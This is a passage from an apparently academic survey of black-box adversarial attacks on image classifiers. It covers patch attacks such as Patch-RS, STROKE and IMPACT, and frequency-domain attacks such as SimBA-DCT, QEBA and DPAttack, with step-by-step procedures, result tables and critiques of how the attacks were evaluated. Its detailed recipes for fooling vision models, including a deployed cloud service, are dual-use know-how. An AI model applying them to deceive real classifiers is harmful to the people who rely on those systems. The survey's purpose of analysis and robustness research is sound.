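| Grey rectangles, reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 6.6% | 9,659 |
| Coloured rectangles, reinforcement learning | 0.0% | 5.4% | 9,681 |
| Up to four textured patches of 4% each | 0.3% | 5.1% | 1,137 |
| Up to eight textured patches of 2% each | 0.3% | 3.1% | 983 |

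Learning where to put the rectangles cut the covered area by nearly two thirds, and using textured patches cut the number of queries by a factor of almost ten. Some of the reduction in queries probably comes from the stopping rule rather than the texture. The single-colour agents keep shrinking their rectangles after the prediction has changed, because a smaller area earns a higher reward, while the textured version stops at the first success.

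The query count also leaves out the advantage the attacker gets from the dictionary, which takes labelled training images and full access to VGG-19 to build. Because the dictionary was built using VGG-19, Yang and colleagues excluded VGG networks from their targets. It still worked well on four other architectures, so the textures were not specific to one network.

### Searching for position and content with Patch-RS

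Patch-RS, from Croce and colleagues, needs neither an agent nor a dictionary. It uses the random search loop of Sparse-RS, but each query now tests either a new position for the patch or a change to its content, never both. With a 20 × 20 patch and 10,000 queries, an untargeted attack runs like this:

1. Start with a black patch and cover it with 1,000 squares of random size and position, each in one of the eight corner colours that Sparse-RS uses.
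2. For four queries, change the content. Pick a random square inside the patch, fill it with a random corner colour, and keep the change if the margin falls.
3. On the fifth query, move the whole patch. Draw a random horizontal and a random vertical shift, and keep the new position if the margin falls.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with smaller and smaller changes. The squares start about 13 pixels wide and are down to single pixels by about query 4,000. The largest permitted shift starts at 168 pixels, three quarters of the image's width, and shrinks steadily to zero.
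5. Late in the search, change just one colour channel of one pixel at a time. Switching off green in a yellow pixel, for example, turns it red.

The shifts have to get smaller because the patch's position and content depend on each other. Early on, the content is still rough and could have some effect on the classifier almost anywhere, so moving the patch a long way loses little. After thousands of accepted changes, the content fits the surrounding pixels, and a long move would probably undo most of that progress. By the end, the attack barely moves the patch and changes only its content.

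The attack succeeds on most images before it reaches the single-channel refinement, which can therefore only matter for the harder ones. The median number of queries, counting failures at the full budget, was 429 on VGG and 438 on ResNet-50. After that many queries, the squares are still about four pixels wide and the patch can still move up to 160 pixels, so a coarse pattern in a suitable place was enough for at least half of the images.

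Croce and colleagues compared Patch-RS with several alternatives on 500 ImageNet images, using one 20 × 20 patch and at most 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Success on VGG | Success on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation (LOAP) | 55.1% | 40.6% |
| PatchAttack, textured, one patch | 46.1% | 49.0% |
| Same position search, content by SignHunter | 82.6% | 75.3% |
| Same position search, content by Square Attack | 85.6% | 78.5% |
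| Patch-RS | 87.8% | 79.5% |
| LOAP with the true gradients (white-box) | 98.3% | 82.2% |

LOAP is a white-box patch attack that alternates between a gradient step on the patch's content and a small shift of its position. To run it as a black-box attack, Croce and colleagues estimated the gradient by adding small random noise to the patch and measuring how the loss changed. Each round takes eleven queries, ten for the gradient and one for the shift, so 10,000 queries allow only about 900 rounds. Patch-RS, by contrast, accepts or rejects a change after every query.

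Croce and colleagues allowed PatchAttack a single patch covering 0.8% of the image, and its success rate on ResNet-50 was 49%. Its own paper reports a rate of over 99%, but there it could place several patches, and even the version that covered the least area used 3.1% of the image on average. The small size may also hurt PatchAttack more than the other methods, because a 20 × 20 patch doesn't hold much texture. The comparison is fair for one small patch but gives little indication of how the two methods would compare on larger areas.

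Most of Patch-RS's advantage seems to come from the shared search loop. Croce and colleagues used two general-purpose attacks, SignHunter and Square Attack, to fill the patch within that loop, and both came close to Patch-RS. On ResNet-50, the gap between Patch-RS and the Square Attack version is one percentage point, about as much as results vary between random seeds.

With true gradients, LOAP did much better than Patch-RS on VGG, but its lead on ResNet-50 was less than three points. LOAP moves its patch only five pixels at a time, so it might get stuck near a poor starting position, while Patch-RS can make larger jumps.

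*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) collected more than 100 million predictions for patches in different places and found that a patch's success depended strongly on its location. Its simple placement rule uses a separate segmentation model to outline the objects in a picture and needs no gradients from the target model. The rule raised success rates by 8 to 13 percentage points over random or fixed positions. Patch-RS searches for good positions from scratch on every image, so starting with a rule like this might save an attacker some queries, though nobody appears to have tested the combination.

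### Adversarial frames

A frame is a patch that runs around the edge of the image. The attacker may change only this thin border, so there is no position to search for, and the object in the middle usually stays uncovered. A frame two pixels wide on a 224 × 224 image contains 1,776 pixels, or 3.5% of the total.

Frame-RS, the version of Sparse-RS for frames, recolours the image's border in chunks. A square that had to fit inside the frame could be at most two pixels wide, so Frame-RS draws larger squares that only partly overlap the frame and recolours just the overlap. This produces strips along the edges and L-shapes at the corners. With 10,000 queries, Frame-RS fooled VGG on 90.2% of images and ResNet-50 on 94.0%. When Croce and colleagues filled the frame using Square Attack instead, with squares kept entirely inside it, success fell to 77.8% and 80.7% respectively.

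These results show that a patch can work without hiding something the classifier needs, since a two-pixel border hides almost nothing and still changed the networks' predictions. The border had a higher success rate than the 20 × 20 patch on ResNet-50, but it also has more than four times as many pixels, so the result doesn't show that the border is a better place to attack.

### Square Attack and its confusing name

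Patch-RS changes only the pixels inside its patch, while the L-infinity version of Square Attack ends up slightly changing almost the whole image. People often group the two because Patch-RS recolours squares inside its patch, an idea that comes from Square Attack.

*Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks, explains how Square Attack keeps to its limit. Suppose a colour value was originally 0.50 and the budget is 0.05. The initial stripes change the value to either 0.45 or 0.55. When a later square covers it, the attack adds or subtracts 0.10, twice the budget, and clips the result to the permitted range. A value of 0.55 therefore either drops to 0.45 or stays at 0.55, because 0.65 is over the limit. In effect, the attack picks a direction for each colour channel in the square at each step.

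The L2 version limits the total size of the change and starts with a grid of squares over the whole image. Each step adds a pair of neighbouring squares with opposite signs, strong in the middle and fading towards their edges, and rescales the perturbation to fit the budget. This concentrates the change more than the L-infinity version does, but doesn't confine it to one region.

Wang and colleagues classify Square Attack by its search step. Mahmood and Rathbun put it among the ordinary score-based attacks and list PatchAttack under "non-traditional" attacks, which don't limit the change by L2 or L-infinity norm. Sorting attacks by how they limit the change makes more sense for comparing the finished images, because it separates faint changes across the whole image from strong changes in one place.

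Square Attack still provides indirect support for patches. Mahmood and Rathbun report that square-shaped changes have a particularly strong effect on convolutional networks, whose filters also process small square windows. Recolouring a block of neighbouring pixels shifts all the values in many of those windows the same way, while random noise tends to cancel out. Changing one block at a time is therefore a good way to search for an attack, whether or not the attacker has to keep the blocks in one place.

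### Irregular pieces and thin strokes

A patch need not be square. *Deformable Patch Attack* defines the outline by a central point and rays of adjustable length, and optimises the rays together with the texture. The optimisation uses gradients, so the attack isn't black-box in its basic form. Two recent attacks also allow flexible shapes but need only queries, and they let the patch split into several pieces.

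Yang, Zuo and colleagues (2025) argue in *IMPACT* that a patch's shape, position, number of pieces and content affect one another, so attacks that optimise them separately will miss good combinations. IMPACT searches over all of them at once. Because a mask that records whether each pixel belongs to the patch already has 50,176 entries, IMPACT encodes the mask and content together as a shorter list of numbers. It first improves a population of these codes by differential evolution, the method behind the one-pixel attack. It then refines the content of the best result with another evolutionary search. A separate procedure can merge nearby regions into connected, irregular patches for use in the physical world.

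*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) instead uses simple pieces. It builds the whole perturbation from thin rotated rectangles, each in one flat colour, which look like scratches on the picture. The length and width of these strokes are fixed in advance, so the search sets only the position of each stroke's centre, its angle and its colour. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, the strokes are 24 pixels long, and at the 1% setting they are one pixel wide. About 21 such strokes, without overlaps, would cover 1% of the image.

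The search has two phases, add and refine:

1. Draw 25 random strokes and try each one separately on the current image. Keep the one that leaves the true class with the lowest probability, even if it is slightly worse than adding nothing.
2. Go on adding strokes this way until the covered area reaches a threshold, or the number of strokes reaches a cap.
3. From then on, take the strokes in turn. Remove one, redraw all the others, and try 25 random replacements. Keep a replacement only if it lowers the probability further than the old stroke did.
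4. Stop when the predicted class changes or the queries run out.

Adding 21 strokes takes 525 queries, so with a limit of 10,000, most of the queries on a difficult image go to refinement. Refinement seems most useful when the area is small. In a test on ResNet-50 with slightly shorter, two-pixel-wide strokes, adding strokes alone fooled the model on 64.0% of images at the 1% setting, and refinement raised this to 84.6%. At 2% the gain was much smaller, from 95.6% to 99.4%. A plausible reason is that the attack chooses the first strokes before the later ones are in place, so replacing them helps more when there are few strokes.

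Gupta and colleagues report these success rates for untargeted attacks at a nominal area of 1%, with 10,000 queries:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 92.8% | 100% | 95.8% |
| IMPACT | 90.0% | 94.6% | 88.4% |
| Patch-RS | 88.2% | 92.4% | 86.2% |
| PatchAttack | 51.0% | 56.2% | 48.4% |

The order is the same for all three models, but the exact gaps may be unreliable. Gupta and colleagues ran only STROKE for this comparison and copied the other rows from the IMPACT paper. When they reran Patch-RS on ResNet-50 at 1%, it reached 83.3%, nearly five points below the copied figure. Each test used only about 500 images, so the 2.8-point difference between STROKE and IMPACT on ResNet-50 could be due to chance. At the 2% setting, however, they ran STROKE, IMPACT and Patch-RS on the same images, and the rates were 98.4%, 95.8% and 92.4% respectively.

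A bigger problem is that STROKE stops adding strokes when the average covered area reaches 1% for a batch of images, not for each image. Once the attack succeeds on an image, it adds no more strokes to it but still counts it towards the average. Easy images, which need only a few strokes, therefore keep the average low while the attack adds more strokes to difficult ones, and a difficult image can end up with well over 1% of its area covered.

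The ablation test gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. At the 1% setting, the attack had fooled 64% of the images when the adding phase ended. If strokes covered an average of 0.5% of the area of those images, they would have to cover an average of about 1.9% of the other 36% for the batch to average 1%. (The 0.5% is a guess, as the paper doesn't give the area for each image, and the cap on strokes may have ended the phase before the average reached 1%.) At the 2% setting, where adding alone fooled 95.6% of images, the few not yet fooled could have gone much further over the limit. Refinement then replaces strokes without checking the area again.

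Patch-RS has no such allowance, because its patch is the same size on every image. STROKE's lead may therefore come partly from extra area on the images that decide the success rate. Extra area doesn't explain the whole lead, since the attack succeeded early on most images, with few strokes. On VGG-16 at 1%, STROKE needed 231 queries on average, enough for only nine or ten strokes, which would cover less than half of the nominal area. Running STROKE with a strict area limit for each image would show how much of the lead remains.

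### What contiguity costs the attacker

The success of scattered pieces suggests that keeping the changed pixels together makes an attack harder. The clearest evidence comes from Croce and colleagues, who tested separate pixels and patches on the same two models with the same query budget. On ResNet-50, the 20 × 20 patch fails on about one image in five, while 50 separate pixels fail on about one in twenty. Both attacks use the same extreme colours and accept changes by the same rule, so the required shape is the most likely cause of the difference.

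Receptive fields may explain part of this. VGG's first layer has 3 × 3 filters, so each changed pixel falls inside nine windows, and fifty widely spaced pixels affect 450. A solid 20 × 20 patch changes eight times as many pixels but affects only 22 × 22 = 484 windows, because neighboring pixels share windows. The separate pixels can also alter several parts of an object at once. The patch completely controls the windows in its interior, but apparently this doesn't make up for being confined to one place.

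Thin strokes benefit from the same arithmetic. A straight line of 24 pixels affects 26 × 3 = 78 windows, and 21 such lines can affect over 1,600, nearly three times as many as a square patch of the same area. This would lead one to expect thin pieces to beat compact ones, but the evidence is mixed. Gupta and colleagues replaced the strokes with other shapes of about the same area, at the 2% setting with 10,000 queries:

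| Shape of each piece | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, 18 × 2 | 99.4% | 96.8% |
| Ellipse, 13.6 × 3.4 | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| Circle, 6.8 across | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Square, 6 × 6 | 93.0% | 96.0% |

The thin rectangle does best on ResNet-50, but the circle beats the longest ellipse there. On the Vision Transformer, the shape hardly matters. All four versions place a few dozen small pieces wherever they are useful, and choosing where to put the pieces probably contributes more than their shape.

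Choosing colours also helps STROKE only slightly. It fooled ResNet-50 on 95.2% of images with plain white strokes of 24 × 2 pixels, against 98.4% when it could choose colours. Single-colour rectangles had needed to cover 18% of the image in the random-sampling attack and more than 5% in the reinforcement-learning one. Those older experiments placed only three rectangles per image, and their figures aren't strictly comparable with STROKE's, but they suggest that large, clumsy shapes limited the early attacks more than a lack of texture did.

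One paper, *BadPatch* (2024), which generates patches for physical use, found instead that square patches worked better than irregular ones of the same size when both were filled with random noise. However, it measured success partly by average precision, a standard score for object detectors, which have to find objects as well as name them. The shapes in the test were also fixed in advance, and their content was not optimised. IMPACT and STROKE can choose an arrangement to suit the image, so they can use an irregular shape to their advantage.

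An attacker who only edits digital files has little reason to keep the changes in a single connected region, but someone who has to put a sticker on a real object does, since one sticker is easier to make and place than twenty exactly spaced scratches. IMPACT has a merging procedure for this reason, and Gupta and colleagues say they don't assume their method's strokes can be physically reproduced. Whether the region is connected also matters to the defender, because some defences guarantee a correct prediction only if the changed pixels fit inside a region of limited size. He, Ma and colleagues (2024) spread their patch over the image to get around such guarantees.

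Some black-box patch attacks use more than one region. PatchAttack could place up to eight patches on an image in its untargeted tests and up to ten in its targeted ones. But an area limit alone does not restrict an attack to patches. One percent of a 224 × 224 image is about 500 pixels, and an attacker who may divide that area into single pixels is running a few-pixel attack with a large L0 budget. Patch results are comparable only if they state the number of pieces and their minimum size as well as the total area.

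## Changing an image through its frequencies

Frequency attacks limit the pattern of a perturbation rather than its location. They may alter every pixel, but usually only by adding smooth waves of light and dark, which an L2 or L-infinity limit keeps faint.

The idea comes from image compression. Coarse patterns carry most of what people need to recognise a picture, so JPEG can discard much of the fine detail without anyone noticing. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, reasoned that classifiers probably rely on coarse patterns too. If so, a random coarse pattern should be more likely than ordinary random noise to change the prediction, and an attacker who tries only coarse patterns should need fewer queries.

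### The discrete cosine transform

The DCT rewrites a grid of colour values as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns. For one colour channel *X* of an image with *d* × *d* pixels, the weight (coefficient) of the pattern (*m*, *n*) is

**V(m, n) = a(m) × a(n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ X(i, j) × cos[π(2i + 1)m / 2d] × cos[π(2j + 1)n / 2d]**

The pixel is in row *i* and column *j*, while *m* and *n* count the half-waves down and across the image. All four indices run from 0 to *d* − 1. The scaling factor *a* is √(1/*d*) for index 0 and √(2/*d*) for every other index. Multiplying each pattern by its coefficient and adding the results gives back the original image exactly.

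Take a tiny channel with 0.9 and 0.5 in the top row and 0.4 and 0.2 in the bottom row. With *d* = 2 there are four patterns, and their values are all +½ or −½:

| Pattern | Top row | Bottom row | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), flat | +½, +½ | +½, +½ | 1.0 |
| (0, 1), left against right | +½, −½ | +½, −½ | 0.3 |
| (1, 0), top against bottom | +½, +½ | −½, −½ | 0.4 |
| (1, 1), chequerboard | +½, −½ | −½, +½ | 0.1 |

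The second coefficient, for example, is (0.9 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.3. Adding the four coefficients with the top-left pixel's signs and halving the sum recovers that pixel: (1.0 + 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.9.

Now suppose the attacker raises the second coefficient from 0.3 to 0.5. Both left-hand pixels rise by 0.1 and both right-hand pixels fall by 0.1, so changing one coefficient has changed all four pixels. The L2 size of this change is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2, the same as the change to the coefficient. The L2 size of a change is the same in coefficients as in pixels for images of any size, so an attacker can keep to an L2 limit without converting back to pixels.

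### Searching the lowest eighth

To build a low-frequency subspace, the attacker keeps only the perturbation's coefficients with small *m* and *n* and sets the rest to zero. The image keeps its own fine detail. On a 224 × 224 colour image, keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each axis leaves 28 × 28 coefficients in each of three channels, so the attacker searches over 2,352 numbers instead of 150,528.

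For this image size, none of the 784 coarse patterns is zero at any pixel, so changing one coefficient alters one colour value in all 50,176 pixels, though very slightly. A change of 0.2 to a coefficient moves each of these values by at most 0.2 × 2/224, or about 0.0018.

Guo, Frank and Weinberger tested their idea by adding random noise of a fixed L2 size to 1,000 ImageNet images. They drew the noise from frequency subspaces of different sizes and counted how often ResNet-50's prediction changed. Noise from the lowest eighth of frequencies along each axis changed the prediction most often, and noise from the full set of frequencies changed it least often. This supports the claim that harmful directions are denser among coarse patterns.

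A small subspace could still leave out the perturbations an attacker needs. To check, they ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong white-box method that looks for the smallest perturbation that works, inside each subspace:

| Share of frequencies kept along each axis | Numbers to search | Success rate | Mean squared change per colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 0.000028 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.000069 |
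| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 |

At one eighth, every image still has a perturbation that works, but its mean squared change is 2.5 times larger (roughly 1.6 times larger in L2). The smallest perturbations must therefore use some fine detail, and coarse ones help because they are easier to find. With only 147 numbers to adjust, the attack fails on almost half of the images, even with full access to the model's gradients.

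### Low-frequency noise in two existing attacks

Many black-box attacks rely on random noise, and an attacker can simply draw that noise from the low-frequency subspace. Guo, Frank and Weinberger did this with two attacks. The first was the label-only Boundary Attack, which goes like this:

1. Start from a random noise image that the model gets wrong, and move it towards the original until it is close to the class boundary.
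2. Add random noise, then rescale so that the image is no further from the original than before.
3. Move a small step towards the original.
4. Keep the result if the model still gets it wrong. Otherwise draw new noise.

Each rejected candidate wastes queries, so the search is faster with noise that more often keeps the image misclassified. The best range of frequencies varied between images. Keeping more frequencies shrank the perturbation quickly during the first 2,500 rounds, but then progress stalled. Searches that kept fewer were slower at first but could end with a smaller perturbation. The attack therefore starts several searches in parallel, keeping between 1/32 and 1/4 of the frequencies along each axis, and repeatedly drops the worse-performing half.

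The second attack, natural evolution strategies (NES), estimates a gradient from the model's scores. It adds many small noise patterns to the image, weights each pattern by the loss it produces, and averages them to find the direction in which the loss changes fastest. The low-frequency version keeps half of the frequencies along each axis. On ResNet-50, counting successful runs only, the median queries were:

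| Attack | Noise from all frequencies | Low-frequency noise | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, untargeted | 4,020 | 1,128 | 3.6 times |
| NES, targeted | 22,389 | 12,444 | 1.8 times |

The Boundary Attack counts as successful here once the mean squared change is below 0.001, an L2 of about 12.3.

Low frequencies may not explain all of the first reduction. The original Boundary Attack queries the model twice per round, partly to adjust the size of its noise. The low-frequency version fixes that size and queries only once. Without this saving, the reduction would be about 1.8 times, the same as for NES. But a large fixed noise size may only work well because the noise is coarse, so low frequencies could still account for some of the saving. The NES result is less ambiguous. Its success rate also rose, from 94.7% to 98.6%, with almost the same L2.

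### SimBA in pixels and in waves

SimBA, the Simple Black-box Attack that Guo and colleagues published in 2019, allows the cleanest comparison between pixels and frequencies, because the search is the same whether its directions are single colour values or cosine patterns:

1. Pick a direction at random that the attack has not yet tried.
2. Add 0.2 times that direction to the image and query the model. Keep the change if the score of the true class falls.
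3. If it doesn't fall, subtract the same amount instead, query again, and keep that change if the score falls.
4. If neither sign helps, discard the direction. Repeat until the predicted class changes.

The cosine version, SimBA-DCT, starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies and adds another 1/32 whenever it has tried them all. *RobPI*, a 2026 paper on private inference, also recommends searching from low frequencies to high to save queries.

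Guo and colleagues ran both versions against ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images:

| Goal | Version | Mean queries | Median queries | Average L2 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Pixel | 1,665 | 944 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| Untargeted | DCT | 1,283 | 582 | 3.06 | 97.8% |
| Targeted | Pixel | 7,899 | 7,038 | 9.53 | 100% |
| Targeted | DCT | 8,824 | 4,854 | 7.04 | 96.5% |

For untargeted attacks, switching from pixels to cosine patterns cut the median number of queries by 38% and the mean by 23%, and made the perturbation smaller. Because the directions are orthogonal, *T* accepted steps of size 0.2 give a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.2 × √*T*. By this formula, the average L2 norms correspond to roughly 400 accepted steps for the pixel version and roughly 235 for the DCT version.

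Low-frequency patterns also lowered the true class's score more often than changes to single colour values did. In a separate test on ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting the change lowered the score for 98% of the low-frequency patterns, compared with 73% of the single colour values. If the model responded linearly, one of the two signs would always work. The response to a low-frequency pattern is probably close to linear because a step of 0.2 is spread faintly over a whole channel, whereas the same step is a large jump for one colour value.

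In targeted attacks, the DCT version has a lower median query count than the pixel version but a higher mean. It failed on a few images even after 60,000 queries, while the pixel version succeeded on every image. Restricting the attack to coarse patterns therefore makes the typical image easier to attack and a few images much harder. Guo and colleagues suggest choosing the range of frequencies separately for each image.

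The advantage disappears on CIFAR-10, where both versions succeeded on every image in targeted attacks but the pixel version needed slightly fewer queries, an average of 322 against 353. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the small image size. A 32 × 32 picture has only 3,072 colour values, so shrinking the search helps much less.

Results also depend on the target model. Guo and colleagues found Inception v3 much harder to attack than ResNet-50, and SimBA-DCT often failed on Inception v3 in Andriushchenko and colleagues' comparison. The ResNet-50 figures are still useful for comparing the two versions of SimBA, but they may overstate how well an attacker would do on another model.

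Steps this faint can also be lost when the image is saved. Ordinary image files store colour values in multiples of 1/255, or about 0.0039. A single SimBA-DCT step changes each value by less than half of that, so if the attacker starts from an ordinary file and has to upload one, rounding removes the first step. The score then stays the same and the attack rejects the step. The attacker would need to take larger steps or change several patterns at once.

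Guo and colleagues used SimBA on Google Cloud Vision to try to remove the top three labels from each of 50 images. It succeeded on about 70% with 5,000 queries, compared with 25% for the low-frequency Boundary Attack. Unlike the Boundary Attack, SimBA uses the service's confidence scores, and that information seems to have mattered more here than the choice of frequencies.

### Estimating gradients from labels with QEBA-F

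Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, give a mathematical account of when a subspace helps. Their attack sees only labels and builds on HopSkipJump (HSJA), an earlier method that estimates the gradient at the class boundary. In the targeted version, the attacker starts from an image that already belongs to the wanted class and brings it closer to the picture it should resemble:

1. At the class boundary, add 100 small random patterns to the current image, one at a time, and query the model with each.
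2. Give each pattern a +1 if the model returns the wanted class and a −1 if it doesn't. The average of the patterns, each multiplied by its sign, is an estimate of the gradient.
3. Take a step in the estimated direction, further into the wanted class.
4. Move back towards the picture until the image reaches the boundary again, using a binary search, and repeat.

QEBA-F draws the patterns in step 1 from the lowest quarter of the frequencies along each axis, which leaves 56 × 56 × 3 = 9,408 numbers. To measure the quality of an estimate, Li and colleagues use its cosine similarity to the true gradient, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For small, mutually orthogonal patterns, they show that

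**expected similarity = c × ρ × √(B / n)**

where *B* is the number of patterns, *n* is the number of dimensions in the subspace, and *c* is about 0.8 when *n* is large. The remaining factor, *ρ*, is the length of the part of the gradient that lies inside the subspace, divided by the gradient's full length.

With 100 patterns in the full space, *ρ* is 1 and the similarity is 0.8 × √(100 / 150,528), or about 0.02. Li and colleagues report that a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions can reach a *ρ* of 0.5, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 × √(100 / 9,408), or about 0.04. They report a similarity of around 0.06, which is higher than the result of their formula. Doubling the similarity in the full space would take four times as many queries.

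A random subspace of the same size brings no gain. It would contain about a quarter of the gradient's length, and the loss from the smaller *ρ* would cancel the gain from the smaller *n*. A subspace therefore helps only if it contains more of the gradient than a random one of its size would. A *ρ* of 0.5 means that a sixteenth of the dimensions contain a quarter of the gradient's squared length, four times the expected share.

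Li and colleagues tested the attack on a ResNet-18 with 50 pairs of ImageNet images. A run counted as a success if the mean squared change was below 0.001:

| Queries | HSJA, all dimensions | QEBA-F, low frequencies | QEBA-S, enlarged noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 16% | 42% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 76% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 84% | 96% | 98% |

QEBA-S draws noise on a 56 × 56 grid instead of using the DCT, then enlarges it to the full image size by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly. With 50 pairs, each two-point gap in the table is a single pair, so the two methods did equally well. The benefit apparently comes from the noise being smooth, and cosine patterns are just one convenient way to make it so. *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Brunner, 2022) uses Perlin noise, a smooth random texture from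 computer graphics, for the same purpose.

*Projection & Probability-driven Black-box Attack* (2020) instead favors low frequencies over low-resolution images, because an attacker can reduce the resolution only so far before the images become useless, which limits how much this can shrink the search. Li and colleagues' comparison doesn't rule out such an advantage for low frequencies in much smaller subspaces, since both of their methods used 9,408 dimensions.

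### The dispute over which frequencies matter

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial perturbations are mainly coarse or fine. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, argue that the strongest ones lie in the high-frequency parts of low-frequency bands. (Their conclusion states this the other way round, but the abstract and most of the analysis agree on this version.)

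Wavelet packet decomposition splits an image into a low-frequency half, *a*, and a high-frequency half, *d*, and then splits each half again. Three rounds give eight bands. Each band's name lists the halves taken from right to left, so *daa* is the result of taking the low half twice and then the high half.

To see which frequency bands perturbations lie in, Zhang and colleagues attacked four networks on three datasets with two white-box methods. They then measured the cosine similarity between the original and attacked images in each band, taking low similarity to mean a strong perturbation. The similarity averaged 0.9996 in *aaa*, the lowest band, but only 0.65 in *daa* and 0.69 in *dad*.

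However, cosine similarity measures a change relative to the band's original content. Suppose an image has a length of 100 in one band and 1 in another, and an attack adds a perpendicular perturbation of length 1 to each. The similarity is 0.99995 in the first band and 0.71 in the second, although the perturbations are equally large. The lowest band contains the picture's overall brightness and colour, so its similarity would stay close to 1 under almost any faint attack. The analysis therefore can't show that the perturbations are largest in *daa* and *dad*. It also describes where gradient-based attacks put their changes, and a query attack may find useful changes faster in other bands.

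Their own black-box attack gives more direct evidence. It works much like SimBA, but on wavelet coefficients:

1. Choose one of the three bands *aaa*, *daa* and *dad*, according to a set of probabilities.
2. Choose several random positions in that band and add or subtract a fixed amount at each.
3. Rebuild the image and query the model. Keep the change if the true class's score falls.
4. Update the probabilities of the bands according to the new score, and repeat.

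Zhang and colleagues then limited the attack to particular bands. Their results on ResNet-50, which match their main CIFAR-10 test, were:

| Bands searched | Success rate | Mean queries | Average L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aaa* only | 95.5% | 182 | 1.79 |
| *daa* only | 63.7% | 263 | 2.20 |
| *dad* only | 82.2% | 219 | 1.94 |
| All three | 99.5% | 235 | 2.35 |

The lowest band alone had the highest success rate of the three bands, with the fewest queries and the smallest perturbation. Adding the other two bands raised the success rate by four points, which fits the SimBA-DCT results, where the attack could not find a coarse perturbation for a few images.

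Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Zhang and colleagues call the *daa* band a high-frequency component, but it is low by the standards of most frequency attacks. It covers roughly the range from one eighth to one quarter of the frequencies, which QEBA-F and the low-frequency version of NES both include. But the *dad* band comes from the high half of the first split, so its 82.2% is evidence that useful perturbations also exist outside the coarse patterns. However, Guo, Frank and Weinberger cite gradient-based experiments in which using only high frequencies did not bring the benefits of using only low ones.

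On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with SimBA and Square Attack on ResNet-50:

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | Average L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelet-packet attack | 99.2% | 426 | 184 | 12.85 |
| SimBA | 98.4% | 560 | 349 | 4.65 |
| Square Attack | 88.6% | 429 | 71 | 13.64 |

The wavelet-packet attack's median query count was about half of SimBA's, but its perturbation was nearly three times as large. SimBA can also use fewer queries by taking larger steps, which makes its perturbation larger, so the comparison doesn't show that the wavelet bands are a better choice. The test probably used the DCT version of SimBA, because SimBA's largest change to any colour value was 0.05, which is too small for a pixel version that needs so few queries.

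### Frequency attacks since 2022

More recent attacks often use frequencies to choose a good starting point. *Magnitude Adversarial Spectrum Search-based Black-box Attack against Image Classification* (2022) presents MASSA, a label-only attack named after the magnitude spectrum, which records the strength of each wave in a picture but not where its crests fall. MASSA creates its initial noise and reduces it in the frequency domain. After 250 queries, its perturbations had an L2 norm about 74% lower than HSJA's. HSJA can make very few gradient estimates in 250 queries, so the gap is better evidence of MASSA's fast start than of how the two would compare after thousands of queries.

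*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea of a good start further and makes the strongest claims among the recent attacks. Its method, DPAttack, improves on a label-only attack called RayS. RayS gives every colour value a plus or minus sign and measures how far the image has to move in the direction set by those signs before the label changes. It begins with all plus signs, flips the signs in smaller and smaller blocks, and keeps each flip that shortens the distance.

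DPAttack replaces the all-plus start with a pattern based on the image's own frequencies:

1. Apply the DCT to small blocks of the original image and measure how strong the different frequencies are.
2. Use these statistics to draw random coefficients, and turn them back into a pattern of plus and minus signs. This takes no queries.
3. Flip signs as RayS does, but choose groups that follow the regions in the starting pattern instead of cutting the image into equal parts.

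The last step addresses a problem that Liu and colleagues call gain cancellation. If some values in a block should go up and others should go down, flipping the whole block helps in some places and hurts in others, so the attacker learns little from the query. Keeping coherent regions together makes this less likely.

Liu and colleagues report higher success rates and better query efficiency than earlier label-only attacks on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and ObjectNet, especially with small query budgets. They also prove that their starting direction has a higher expected similarity to the signs of the true gradient than a random one. An imperfect direction can be enough. In earlier work on score-based attacks, getting the signs right for the top 20% to 30% of the gradient's values gave success rates above 70%. Although frequencies guide the search, the finished perturbation is not limited to coarse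 patterns, since every colour value moves up or down by the same amount.

Other recent attacks keep the low-frequency subspace. *GSBAᴷ* (2025), a score-based attack, draws its noise from the same 9,408 dimensions as QEBA-F. *AdvSplat* (2026) uses low-frequency coefficients to attack models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes with fewer queries, so the approach is not specific to classifiers. Attackers also use frequencies to help perturbations transfer between models, for instance by altering an image's spectrum to imitate different models.

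Even in a small subspace, the attacker must still choose a search method. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2025), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, compared several, including NES and consensus-based optimisation, in which a group of candidate perturbations moves towards a weighted average that favours the best ones. No single method was best for every goal. The consensus method did better on targeted CIFAR-10 attacks and untargeted ImageNet attacks but came last on targeted ImageNet attacks.

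The DCT's main advantage is that it requires no knowledge of the target. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (2020) describes cosine patterns as particularly efficient for an attacker with no other information. But if the attacker has a white-box model that is close enough to the target, directions taken from that model's internal representations may need fewer queries than cosine patterns.

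## Testing pixels one at a time with help from a second model

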